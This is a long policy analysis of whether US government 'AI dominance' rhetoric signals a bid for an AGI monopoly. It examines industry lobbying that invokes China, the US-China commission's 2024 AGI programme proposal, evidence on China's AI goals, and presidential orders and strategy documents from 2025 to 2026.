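The connection is clearer where companies cited China to oppose particular rules. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the claim that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies", according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the AI Action Plan and brought it into every proposal, Transformer found. One proposal, to loosen copyright restrictions on the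 data that companies use to train AI, would have given them cheaper access to books and is hard to see as a bid for world domination.

Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, has said that officials who favour regulation change their position when he mentions China and start saying that "we need to beat the Chinese", as Responsible Statecraft reported. He has an interest in exaggerating his persuasiveness, but his account has some independent support. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analysed the themes of the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024 and found that industry witnesses linked unfettered AI development to the defence of American values against China, and that a number of senators then made the same link.

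### How the story became official

The talking point was occasional at first but later acquired its own institutions. According to the AI Now Institute's 2023 account, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and Eric Schmidt chaired, closed in October 2021. That same month, Schmidt founded the privately funded Special Competitive Studies Project, with much the same leadership and goals. Also in 2021, 12 former security officials argued in a letter that new competition laws would help China. *Politico* later found that all 12 had ties to organisations funded by or otherwise linked to large technology companies.

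By 2025 the industry was getting government support from the race as well as protection against new rules. The AI Now Institute later described an "AI arms race 2.0" in which the government also offers investment and subsidies and uses export controls in the name of the national interest. Some people from the industry had joined the government by then. Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, and Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, advised Palantir's chief executive and is now a senior official at the State Department.

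This overlap makes it hard to separate the two benign explanations. Officials who say that winning means selling American technology may be describing a national strategy, repeating a message that benefits their former employers, or both. The overlap also weakens the idea that politicians use race language only to appeal to voters, because some of the people who used it to ask for favours can now grant them.

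The language has spread to both parties. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said much the same, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Speakers who use this language often want to change how Americans behave. In January 2026, for example, Sacks warned that the country could lose the race because of its own "pessimism" (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*).

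### Profitable and sincere

People can profit from a belief and still hold it. *Axios* reporters who spoke to unnamed senior Biden officials found them more preoccupied with China than they were in public. Every move, the reporters wrote, "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". If race language had been a performance for Congress, the officials should have cared less about China in private. Lobbyists may have persuaded them, but planners in Beijing still have to deal with what American officials believe.

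In their review of the literature on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks also found that commercial interest only partly explains the framing. They concluded that it comes largely from officials and commentators who treat AI as a national security issue because it has military uses. Critics make several claims about the framing, including that it promotes the interests of technology and defence companies.

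The companies also want different things. Nvidia loses a large market when Washington restricts chip sales and has called the controls "misguided", while Anthropic wants them tighter. Each says that its preferred policy is how America wins. This supports the view that race language means little, since people can use it to argue for opposite policies. But it also counts against the simple story that "the industry" wrote American policy for its own profit. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the research organisations that the article credits with shaping Biden's controls.

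*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that the race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. He thinks the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies. Transformer points out that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI, though several Chinese companies say they are pursuing it. If China is not in the race, American leaders are wrong about their rival, but they could still be trying to win. A false belief that China was close to AGI might even make a bid for monopoly more likely.

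### Foreign listeners

Language meant for a domestic audience can also affect debates abroad. When the White House released the AI Action Plan in July 2025, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai. The plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", may have been meant for Congress, but a Chinese participant told a meeting there that it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

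Describing AI development as a race can make it one. Contributors to a Cambridge collection of essays, covered by Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, warn that this effect matters more than whether the framing is accurate. Rendall and colleagues likewise think that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. Lobbying can also have material effects. Even if a company sought export controls only to hurt a competitor, the controls can still stop a Chinese laboratory from buying chips.

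A careful planner who knows about Washington's lobbying should nevertheless be less alarmed by speeches about AI dominance. If companies find this language useful whatever the government intends, a harmless government is almost as likely to use it as one seeking a monopoly, so hearing it should barely change the planner's estimate of American aims. The planner should then give less weight to what Americans say about the race and more to what they build, fund and refuse to sell.

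### Where the three readings part

The three readings lead to different expectations on five points:

| Point in dispute | If it is a bid for monopoly | If it is about market leadership | If it is about domestic politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an AGI programme? | Yes, with state money and direction | No, companies develop AI for their customers | Mostly proposals, which yield contracts for existing companies |
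| What does "dominance" mean? | A position no other country can contest | The largest share of users, chips and standards | Whatever helps the speaker's current request |
| What does Genesis do? | Builds a decisive capability under the name of science | Gives American science and industry better tools | Puts a grand name on work that laboratories and companies already wanted |
| Does Washington withhold technology? | Yes, broadly and for good, even when American companies lose sales | Only the most sensitive products, with wide sales of the rest | It depends on which companies have the most influence |
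| How has Beijing reacted? | As if it faced a threat to its survival | By competing for customers and reducing its dependence | By discounting the speeches and watching the rules |

The first four points can be checked against what the United States has done. Beijing's reaction is weaker evidence of American aims, because Chinese officials may be mistaken about them or have other reasons to sound alarmed. It is much better evidence of whether a wary rival would draw the hostile conclusion. The evidence need not all favour one reading. An administration could sell chips to most of the world, let its companies write their own rules and still try to deny China the one capability it thought decisive.

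## Whether the government adopted the commission's AGI programme

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress to create a programme able to reach AGI before anyone else, which a country bidding for a monopoly would need. Two years later there is no public sign that Congress or the president has created one, and the commission has moved on to other subjects. One commissioner justified the request by saying that China was already racing to AGI, but the public evidence for that was thin at the time and is still mixed.

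### What the commission asked for

The Republican and Democratic leaders of the House and Senate each appoint three of the 12 commissioners, so neither party's appointees have a majority. In 2024 the commissioners heard 59 witnesses at six public hearings and received classified briefings. The AGI programme seems to have come from Michael Kuiken, a former Senate aide, who told Axios early in 2025 that he had "put this idea on the table".

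The commissioners voted unanimously for the report as a whole. By MeriTalk's count, only six of its 32 recommendations dealt with competition in emerging technology. The second on the list would have ended duty-free imports of goods worth less than $800. A commissioner who cared most about cheap Chinese imports could have voted for the report without thinking much about AGI. Still, the commissioners listed the AGI programme first, and specialists noticed. In Hyperdimensional's *questions unasked and unanswered*, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later helped to write the AI Action Plan, called the commission well respected in Washington and wrote that its first recommendation made every AI policy researcher's phone light up at once.

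The commission wanted a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The word "acquiring" implies that the government would end up with AGI of its own, or at least assured access to it, rather than only encouraging its invention. But the commissioners gave the goal as "U.S. AGI leadership" and did not propose to keep AGI from other countries. They dealt with denial in their fourth recommendation, which included a task force on "limiting China's access to and development of advanced technologies" that threaten American security. Together, the AGI programme and the task force would supply two of the three elements of a monopoly bid. The commissioners did not connect the two proposals, but both are on the same page, and a reader in Beijing could easily connect them.

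The commission also asked Congress for "broad multiyear contracting authority" and money for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Federal agencies normally cannot commit money that Congress has not yet appropriated, so their suppliers can seldom count on next year's orders. Under a multiyear contract, an agency commits to several years of purchases and usually owes the company a cancellation charge if it stops early. The company can then borrow to build a data centre because it has a committed buyer. The government's payments are installment costs in Quek's sense, and the cancellation charge makes them harder to stop. A large multiyear contract for AGI would therefore be much better evidence of American intentions than the report that proposed it.

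The commissioners did not say how large the AGI programme should be. Tong reported for Reuters, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that they stressed partnerships between government and business but gave no specific investment strategy. The proposal set a goal but no budget or deadline, so Congress could not simply vote it through.

### How a DX rating works

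The most concrete part of the recommendation was that the Secretary of Defense should give a "DX" rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". This rating is part of the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, rules under the Defense Production Act of 1950 that let the government move its orders ahead of other customers'.

Ordinary commercial orders have no rating. Most military orders are rated DO, and a supplier that cannot meet every deadline must fill them before unrated orders. DX orders go ahead of both. The Defense Department reserves the DX rating for programmes of the highest national priority, such as the Columbia-class submarines that will carry nuclear missiles.

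Suppose a factory can make ten large electrical transformers this year. It has sold six to a commercial data centre and four to an army base under a DO rating. Then an AGI project places a DX order for eight, for delivery this year. The factory must supply all eight to the AGI project and the remaining two to the army, and the commercial data centre gets none until next year. The factory must also put the DX rating on its own orders for the steel and copper it needs, so the priority passes down the supply chain.

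The Manhattan Project had a similar privilege. General Leslie Groves obtained authority to use the highest wartime rating, AAA, within days of his appointment to run the project in September 1942.

A DX rating would not provide funding or expand factory capacity. It also would not bind foreign companies, and Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The commission's phrase is also very broad. If every chip, server and cable in the AI industry had a DX rating, AI companies would mostly displace one another's orders, and submarine builders would lose much of their advantage.

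The Secretary of Defense can already assign a DX rating without a new law. If no AI project has one, the Defense Department has chosen not to assign it, regardless of what Congress thinks of the commission's proposal.

### Why the commissioners wanted it

Kuiken told Axios that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States needed to be the first mover. He expected the government to proceed through contracts with AI companies and left the details to the executive branch. He pointed out that both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had relied on contracts with industry.

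That is true, but it leaves open who would own the result. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium for the Manhattan Project, while the government owned the plant and the plutonium. If the government instead bought access to a company's AGI, the company might be free to sell access to other customers, including foreign ones. The programme would look much like a bid for monopoly only if the government controlled the finished system.

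When Axios asked about the risk of people losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks and said he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". This is a reason to prefer that the United States has AGI if somebody must, but it doesn't address the worry that nobody could control it.

Kuiken's main argument was that the commissioners should assume China's progress could surprise them at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. This makes sense if coming second would be disastrous, but it is hard to see what evidence could count against it, because a lack of visible Chinese activity is also what the commissioners would see before a surprise. A Chinese planner could reason the same way about the United States.

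Jacob Helberg's claim that China was already racing towards AGI can be checked, unlike Kuiken's assumption. Helberg also warned that China's progress might shift the global balance of power, according to Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*.

### What the commission knew about China

Garrison Lovely, writing in Obsolete, searched the report and found no evidence in it for Helberg's claim. Helberg did not reply to his request for comment. Lovely did not rule out that China was rushing to build AGI, but he asked why, if solid evidence existed, the commissioners had left it out of a report with 344 endnotes.

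The evidence may have been secret, since the commission puts some of what it learns into a classified annex. Kuiken's advice not to wait for the intelligence agencies makes this less likely, because someone who had read a secret report of a Chinese crash programme would have had less need to ask colleagues to assume that China might surprise them.

Lovely also found technical errors. The report refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, calls OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company, and says that generative AI models "transmit algorithms into text". These mistakes are embarrassing in a report that recommends a national effort to build the most advanced AI in history. They are a good reason to doubt the commissioners' judgement of what AGI would require, but not to doubt that China wanted it, since an analyst can confuse a chatbot with its underlying model and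 still be right about China's aims.

The Chinese government's 2017 AI plan, which is more relevant, aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030. Lovely put this at about $190 billion and compared it with a commercial forecast for that year of $155 billion for China's AI market and $224 billion for America's. A government that expected AGI by 2030 would surely have set a higher target. But the plan predates ChatGPT by five years, so it is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders thought in 2024.

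Steve Hsu, an American physicist who had long argued that Chinese science would overtake the West's, gave a more recent account of his conversations with officials, investors and researchers in China in 2024. According to Gwern's summary, in a comment that Obsolete reprinted, there was no Chinese Manhattan Project, and nobody wanted to spend a billion dollars on a single training run without clear support from the top. Many people were confident that China could let the Americans go first and catch up a few years later. This is a second-hand report of one visitor's impressions, but the visitor was inclined to talk up China's abilities.

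Lovely's comparison with the missile gap is a useful warning about how such claims can spread. The false belief that the Soviet Union was ahead helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency in 1960 and was used to justify a large American build-up. The United States could eventually count Soviet missiles in satellite photographs, but photographs cannot show whether a Chinese data centre is training a shopping assistant or an early attempt at AGI. A mistaken belief in an AGI race could therefore last much longer.

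### Later evidence on whether China was racing

In April 2026 Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, testified to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Chan (2026) said that Chinese policymakers aimed to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, rather than to reach AGI. He described China as running several races: to make models more efficient, to get more people to use them, and to put AI into robots and other machines.

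Spending supports Chan's view. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest more than $53 billion over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chan said the United States would have the decisive advantage if the contest were only about computing power and AGI.

The commission's own staff came to a similar conclusion. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) described a Chinese strategy based on wide adoption and steady improvement instead of "a single breakthrough model". She found that the largest known American training run of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 33 times as much computation as the largest Chinese one, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

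Luong also points out that the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can be translated as "artificial general intelligence", but in Chinese policy documents it means AI with broad abilities, not necessarily AI that matches people at everything. Officials who use it are usually thinking about productivity and tools for particular industries, so an American who read "AGI" in a translated plan could mistakenly believe that Beijing had adopted OpenAI's goal.

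Some Chinese companies do want AGI, however. Chan named DeepSeek and Alibaba. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called AGI his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that it was Alibaba's primary objective. The Chinese government supports the AI industry with cheap electricity and subsidies, so it may be helping companies towards AGI even if its own plans have other aims.

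China's government also has a crash programme, for self-sufficiency in chips rather than AGI. Chan described it as "Manhattan Project-like" and attributed its urgency mainly to American export controls. A country can have good reasons to want domestic chips without any interest in AGI, but having them in large numbers would also leave it much better placed to train an AGI later.

Luong leaves open whether Chinese companies concentrate on cheap, efficient models by choice or because they cannot get enough chips. If it is a choice, more chips will mean more robots and chatbots, but if a shortage is the reason, more chips might allow China to join the race to AGI that Helberg thought it had already joined.

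By August 2026, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) had found that AGI was rising on Beijing's list of AI priorities but was not the "North Star" for Chinese developers that it was in Silicon Valley. It might never become one, and CNAS described China's approach as a messy mixture that was still developing.

American officials have also become more worried about a different kind of Chinese success, in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that China was deliberately giving these models away to make other countries depend on them. It also found that much of China's apparent progress relied on abilities extracted from American models. Chan agreed that Chinese laboratories copy from American systems but thought copying could not fully explain their progress.

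Open weights are hard to reconcile with a Chinese bid for an AGI monopoly. A state that wanted sole control of a decisive capability would be unlikely to let its companies publish their best models for Americans to download. It might allow this while its models were behind and stop once they were ahead, so whether Chinese companies keep publishing their best models will be better evidence of the state's aims as the gap closes.

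Helberg's statement was therefore misleading when he made it. Some Chinese companies were trying to build AGI, but he spoke of "China", and there was no good public evidence that the state was racing for it. Chinese military researchers made a similar mistake when they treated Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power.

### What Congress and the executive branch did

Kuiken and Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, spent early 2025 promoting the report to lawmakers and officials. Axios expected work on specific legislation to pick up once Congress had finished with the budget. Nearly two years later, the results are meagre:

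| What the commission asked for | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A funded programme to race to and acquire AGI | No public sign of a law creating one or an appropriation for it |
| Broad multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies | No public sign of a special authority for AGI; agencies buy AI through ordinary contracts |
| A DX rating for AI | No public sign of one |

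The defence authorisation act that Trump signed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. The committee must study where the technology is heading, how adversaries are pursuing it and how the armed forces should adopt and govern it, and must report to Congress by the end of January 2027. The provision shows that Congress takes the possibility of AGI seriously enough to want advice, but it does not direct anyone to build AGI, and an authorisation act sets policy without itself providing money.

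In mid-2025, the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to adapt their models to national security work. These agreements were the nearest thing to Kuiken's contracts with AI companies. Even the full $800 million would be less than half a day of the combined spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026.

Private spending on this scale may be the main reason the proposal was not adopted. Congress would have struggled to find tens of billions of dollars for AGI, while companies spent hundreds of billions without needing a vote. The Genesis Mission's stated purpose is to apply AI to science, although it is sometimes treated as the commission's programme under another name.

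Washington also did not act in 2026 as if it had a timetable for AGI. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI joined Anthropic that month in pledging to slow down, and that OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", but on 29 September he signed a voluntary safety accord with the heads of the leading companies. A president racing to AGI through those companies would probably have objected to the pause. Congress was not holding the companies back either, since Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

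### What became of the idea at the commission

USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) has 28 recommendations, of which the commissioners again singled out ten. None of the nine that are public asks for an AGI programme. The closest is a national goal called "Quantum First", under which the United States would lead in quantum computing by 2030. For this recommendation, the commissioners explicitly presumed that China was racing to build quantum computers able to break codes and was probably hiding its most advanced work.

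The commission's second recommendation is classified, and the commission has disclosed only that it concerns competition with China in advanced technology. It could be a renewed call for an AGI programme, a proposal for sabotage or something much more routine. A suspicious foreign planner will notice it, but a secret recommendation from a body with no power to act is weak evidence of what the government is doing.

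The 2025 commissioners were more specific about restricting China's access. They wanted Congress to let Chinese customers use the most powerful exportable chips only by renting them through the cloud, where American companies could watch for military use and cut off access. The AGI programme and the restrictions had appeared on the same page in 2024, but by 2025 the commissioners had dropped the programme from their public priorities and kept the restrictions.

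The following year the commission turned to data and Chinese models. 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of a Reuters report, quotes Kuiken in August calling a national data strategy "our most important recommendation". The AGI programme faded even though Kuiken, its champion, was still on the commission and was by then its vice chair. In the same article the China analyst Denis Simon says that Beijing regards the commission as a participant in policymaking rather than a neutral fact-finder. If so, Chinese officials may have given its AGI proposal more weight than Congress did.

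USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), released on 18 November, has a chapter on China's "bid to control" AI from chips to finished models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarises the report's 30 recommendations, including security reviews for Chinese models in sensitive uses and a requirement that companies selling advanced chips to China certify that American buyers will not face shortages. The summary doesn't mention an AGI programme. It may be incomplete, but it would probably have included something as newsworthy as a second call for a Manhattan Project.

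### What the absence of a programme is worth

The government has so far done little to adopt the commission's proposal, which fits the market and domestic readings of "dominance" better than the monopoly reading. How much this should reassure a rival depends on how likely a government that wanted a monopoly would be to pursue it without a visible programme.

In the earlier hypothetical example, dominance language raised a planner's estimate of the chance of a monopoly bid to 27 per cent. Suppose that 50 per cent of governments seeking a monopoly would show no public programme after two years, because they had hidden it or were relying on private companies, and that 95 per cent of other governments would show none. Seeing no programme would then lower the estimate to about 16 per cent. If the figure for governments seeking a monopoly were 80 per cent, the estimate would fall only to 24 per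 cent. A planner who thinks of OpenAI and Google as the national programme will therefore be only slightly reassured by the lack of a public one.

### How a programme would show itself

A large appropriation for AGI would be the clearest evidence that the government had adopted the programme, especially if it came with multiyear contracts. Congress can also fund programmes secretly, but the amount it could hide is limited. The whole US intelligence budget is roughly $100 billion a year, less than a sixth of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026. The government would find it very hard to match their data centres in secret.

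The government would spend less if it let companies develop AGI and took control near the end. The signs would then appear at the companies, where officials might take custody of the finished model's weights, require security clearances for the researchers and forbid sales to other customers. Any of these measures alone could be a precaution against theft or accidents. They would look like a national AGI programme if the government also set the technical goal, paid for the work and kept the result for itself.

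A DX rating would be hard to keep secret. Suppliers have to know an order has priority before they can move it to the front of the queue, and they must pass the rating on to their own suppliers, so hundreds of companies would soon know about it. Microsoft and Google would also find out if their equipment orders were delayed to make way for the government's.

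## What presidential documents mean by dominance

Because there is no sign of an AGI programme, the case that the US is seeking a monopoly depends more on what the president has signed. Since January 2025, Trump has repeatedly made "dominance" the goal, but the instructions that follow range from cancelling old policies to withholding broadband money from states. The table covers the main documents up to the renaming of AI in September 2026.

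| Document | Key phrase | Where the United States would dominate | Mention of China | Mention of AGI | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14179, 23 January 2025 | "global AI dominance" | AI in general | No | No | Write an action plan and undo Biden-era policies that hinder the goal |
| AI Action Plan, 23 July 2025 | "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance | All technology in the foreword; AI systems, chips and standards in the rest | Yes | No | None that bind; it recommends more than 90 actions |
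| Order 14320, 23 July 2025 | "continued technological dominance" | Foreign markets and standards | No | No | Set up a programme to export American AI |
| Genesis order, 24 November 2025 | "global technology dominance" | Technology, by means of AI | No | No | Build a computing platform for science |
| National Security Strategy, December 2025 | American technology should "drive the world forward" | Technology and standards | Yes | No | None that bind |
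| Order 14365, 11 December 2025 | "race with adversaries for supremacy" | The AI industry | No | No | Challenge state AI laws |
| Order 14409, 2 June 2026 | "our global AI dominance" | AI, especially in cybersecurity | No | No | Strengthen cyber defences and set up voluntary model testing |

None of these documents mentions AGI. Trump's advisers almost certainly knew about the commission's November 2024 call for AGI, so they probably left the term out deliberately. That fits Sriram Krishnan's dismissal of AGI as a distraction, but a government with a secret AGI programme would also leave the term out.

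Most of the documents also refer to "adversaries" without naming China, though this wording would not reassure Chinese officials. The Commerce Department's list of foreign adversaries includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, but only China competes with the United States in advanced AI.

### From "leadership" to "dominance"

Trump had set a very similar goal in February 2019, during his first term, when he made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance" America's "leadership position" in AI. In Order 14179, he kept the verbs but changed the noun, making it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025).

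The new word, "dominance", could reflect a bigger ambition or just a change in house style. In April 2025 Trump also signed an order on restoring America's "maritime dominance", at a time when American shipyards built less than 1 per cent of the world's commercial ships. He presumably did not mean that the US should have a monopoly on ships.

The verbs are more informative, since a country can sustain only what it already has. In January 2025 the United States was not the only country with advanced AI. Three days before the order, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that anyone could download and that rivalled the best reasoning model OpenAI then sold. If the United States was already dominant, as "sustain" implies, dominance cannot mean being the only country with advanced AI.

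Trump and his advisers have not used "dominance" consistently, however. In July 2025 the summary of *America's AI Action Plan* described a "race to achieve global dominance", as though the country did not have it yet. By December Trump was again speaking of sustaining it. In June 2026 he opened Order 14409 by declaring that the United States "continues to lead the world" in AI, while the accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says the country continues "to dominate globally". The drafters seem to treat leading and dominating as the same thing.

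The word "enhance" has no upper limit, so a dominance that began as a lead could end as a monopoly, but Trump's 2019 order used the same verb with "leadership".

Order 14179 also uses the same broad legal definition of AI that Trump later applied to "Super Intelligence". The definition comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which Congress passed in January 2021, and no country could be the sole owner of everything it covers. Trump might still have wanted a monopoly of something narrower, such as AGI, but nothing in the order singles it out. Apart from the action plan, the order's instructions concern Biden's policies. For example, it gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memos on how federal agencies use and buy AI.

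### The foreword and the space race

Trump's boldest wording is in the foreword to the Action Plan, where he called "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance a national security imperative and wrote that breakthroughs in AI and similar technologies could reshape the global balance of power. This passage is the strongest support for reading dominance as a bid for monopoly, because it links a position nobody can contest to power over other countries.

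But the dominance in that sentence is over technology as a whole. No government could be the sole owner of every technology, so the phrase reads more like a boast than a plan. A Chinese planner might reasonably reply that AI is the first technology on the list and that the other pages are all about AI.

In the introduction that follows, three of Trump's senior officials, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, wrote that whoever had the largest "AI ecosystem" would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. They wanted the United States "and its allies" to win the AI race, as the United States had won the space race.

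Having the largest ecosystem implies that other countries have smaller ones. A country could also have the largest ecosystem one year and lose its place the next, so this race has no finish line, unlike the race to the Moon. This definition of winning is close to the one Sacks gave when he spoke of supplying 80 per cent of the world's computing power, and it is hard to reconcile with a single contest that settles everything. The military benefits are the exception. The officials did not say how large they would be, and a rival that expected them to be overwhelming would not be reassured by talk of an ecosystem.

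### What the plan would do at home

The body of the plan is much less grand. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an online archive's copy of the text, has 30 headings under three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

The innovation pillar begins by demanding that America have "the most powerful AI systems in the world" and lead in using them. Trump's advisers thought that slow adoption by large organisations was holding AI back more than any shortage of models. They therefore recommended places where companies could test AI under lighter rules, retraining for workers who lose their jobs, and larger scientific datasets. One heading is about fake videos as evidence in court. A government could want all of this simply to have a successful AI industry.

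The same pillar contains the best textual evidence against a monopoly bid. Trump's advisers wanted the government to support open-weight models, which anyone, including Chinese companies, can download and modify, and noted that such models could become global standards. But they left each developer to decide whether to release its models this way, and the most capable American models have generally been closed, so the policy would share less capable ones.

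The military recommendations are harder to classify. The plan's goal for the armed forces is to maintain "global military preeminence", which the United States has sought since the Second World War. The Pentagon would make agreements with cloud companies for priority access to their computers in a national emergency. This is weaker than the DX rating that the commission wanted, because it would apply only in an emergency and would rest on agreements instead of compulsion. Intelligence agencies would also collect more information on foreign projects working on the most advanced AI systems. Both a country bidding for a monopoly and one afraid of falling behind would want that information.

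In the infrastructure pillar, "AI dominance" depends on electricity. The advisers wrote that American generating capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. They recommended faster permits, federal land for data centres and training for electricians. They also wanted American AI to run on American products, with no hardware or software from adversaries. That would protect the United States from sabotage and help its manufacturers, but it would not stop China from building its own data centres.

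One item would have the government set standards for data centres that can resist the most capable foreign attackers. The advisers said this was because AI will process some of the government's most sensitive intelligence. From abroad, the item would look more sinister than the others because a secret AGI project would need the same kind of data centre, but the precautions would be sensible for either purpose.

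### The alliance and the "free-riders"

Only three of the 30 headings are mainly about keeping technology from other countries, and all three are in the diplomacy and security pillar. These three would matter more to China than most of the other headings combined.

The pillar starts by proposing that the United States export complete packages of chips, models and software to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". It describes failing to meet foreign demand as an "unforced error", because the customers would turn to America's rivals. Trump's order on these exports, signed the same day and available as Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, treated worldwide adoption of American AI as a way to secure continued dominance. This is the clearest case in which "dominance" must mean leadership, since a country cannot keep a monopoly on something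 by supplying it to everyone who will take it.

To belong to the alliance, however, countries would have to adopt American export controls and avoid "backfilling", which means selling an adversary what the United States will not. Trump's advisers proposed penalizing allies that backfilled with the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which lets Washington restrict goods made abroad with American technology, and secondary tariffs, which punish a country for its dealings with a third. They also wanted the allies' controls to match "all future controls" that the United States might impose, so allies would be agreeing to restrictions that had not yet been written.

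The stated purpose of this pillar is to prevent adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". In economics, a free rider is someone who enjoys a benefit without paying for it. That describes stealing designs or copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers, but not a Chinese company that pays full price for an American chip. The pillar's measures would stop that purchase too, so "free-riding" misleadingly understates what the plan would prevent.

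Trump's advisers were blunter about computing power. They wrote that it enables "both economic dynamism and novel military capabilities", and that denying it to adversaries is therefore a matter of both "geostrategic competition and national security". Their reasoning covers economic growth as well as military power, whereas defenders of export controls often present them as a way to keep chips out of weapons. A reader in Beijing could fairly conclude that Washington wanted to hold back China's economy along with its army.

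The advisers also observed that America and its close allies have "near-monopolies" on many parts of the chip-making process. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The advisers wanted to extend the controls from these large machines to the components inside them, which China would need to build its own. This is plainly denial, because it would hinder a rival from learning to make the product, beyond refusing to sell it.

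Another passage suggests that the advisers did not expect denial to work for long. In the section on testing models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, they wrote that the risks in American models are probably a "preview" of what adversaries will have "in the near future". Officials who expected to keep a decisive capability to themselves would not have assumed that their rivals would soon have it.

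The plan goes beyond leadership but falls short of a bid for monopoly. It would share American AI widely and try to slow one group of countries, while assuming that those countries would follow fairly soon. The plan could still be dangerous for China if even a short lead were decisive, but it contains no argument that a short lead would be, and no programme to reach AGI first.

### Later documents

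The National Security Strategy of December 2025 is the only one of these documents that discusses domination directly. In it, the administration rejected "the ill-fated concept of global domination" for the United States and promised to stop other countries from achieving it. It also made clear that American technology and standards in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing should set the world's direction.

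Both statements can be sincere only if dominance in AI would not mean dominating the world. Someone who believed that the winner of an AI race could dictate to every other country would have seen the contradiction. The strategy is therefore modest evidence that its drafters did not think AI would give the winner that power. But a government can make such statements without meaning them, and the promise to prevent other countries from becoming too dominant would probably stay with a Chinese reader longer than the other statement.

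A few days later, Trump used a stronger word than dominance for a purely domestic purpose. In Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he declared the country to be in a "race with adversaries for supremacy". His main example of a threat to that supremacy was a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms. He directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some federal money for high-speed internet.

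The order contains no measures to restrict, spy on or compete with a foreign country, and it is the best evidence among these documents for the domestic reading. The president invoked a struggle for supremacy in an order meant to overrule Colorado, so foreign analysts should expect such phrases from him whatever his aims abroad.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 comes from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rather than the president, and the dominance it describes is explicitly military. Hegseth told his department to speed up "military AI dominance" by becoming an "AI-first" fighting force, with projects that included drone swarms and AI agents for planning battles. China has good reason to take this seriously. But Hegseth also wanted the armed forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, by which time businesses and consumers in many other countries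 would be using the same models. His strategy depends on the American military adopting AI faster than its rivals, but it does not require those rivals to have no AI.

Trump returned to the theme of dominance in June 2026 with Order 14409, an order about computer security published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). AI systems were then becoming much better at finding weaknesses in software. The director of the National Security Agency was to decide which models were capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models", and agencies would measure this with classified tests. Developers could then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government would help select.

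This order comes closer than the others to dealing with a capability that might be decisive. A model that can break into most computer networks would be a formidable weapon, and American officials would see it before anyone else outside the company and have a say in who saw it next. A rival might suspect that the 30 days were for attacking its networks before it could repair them.

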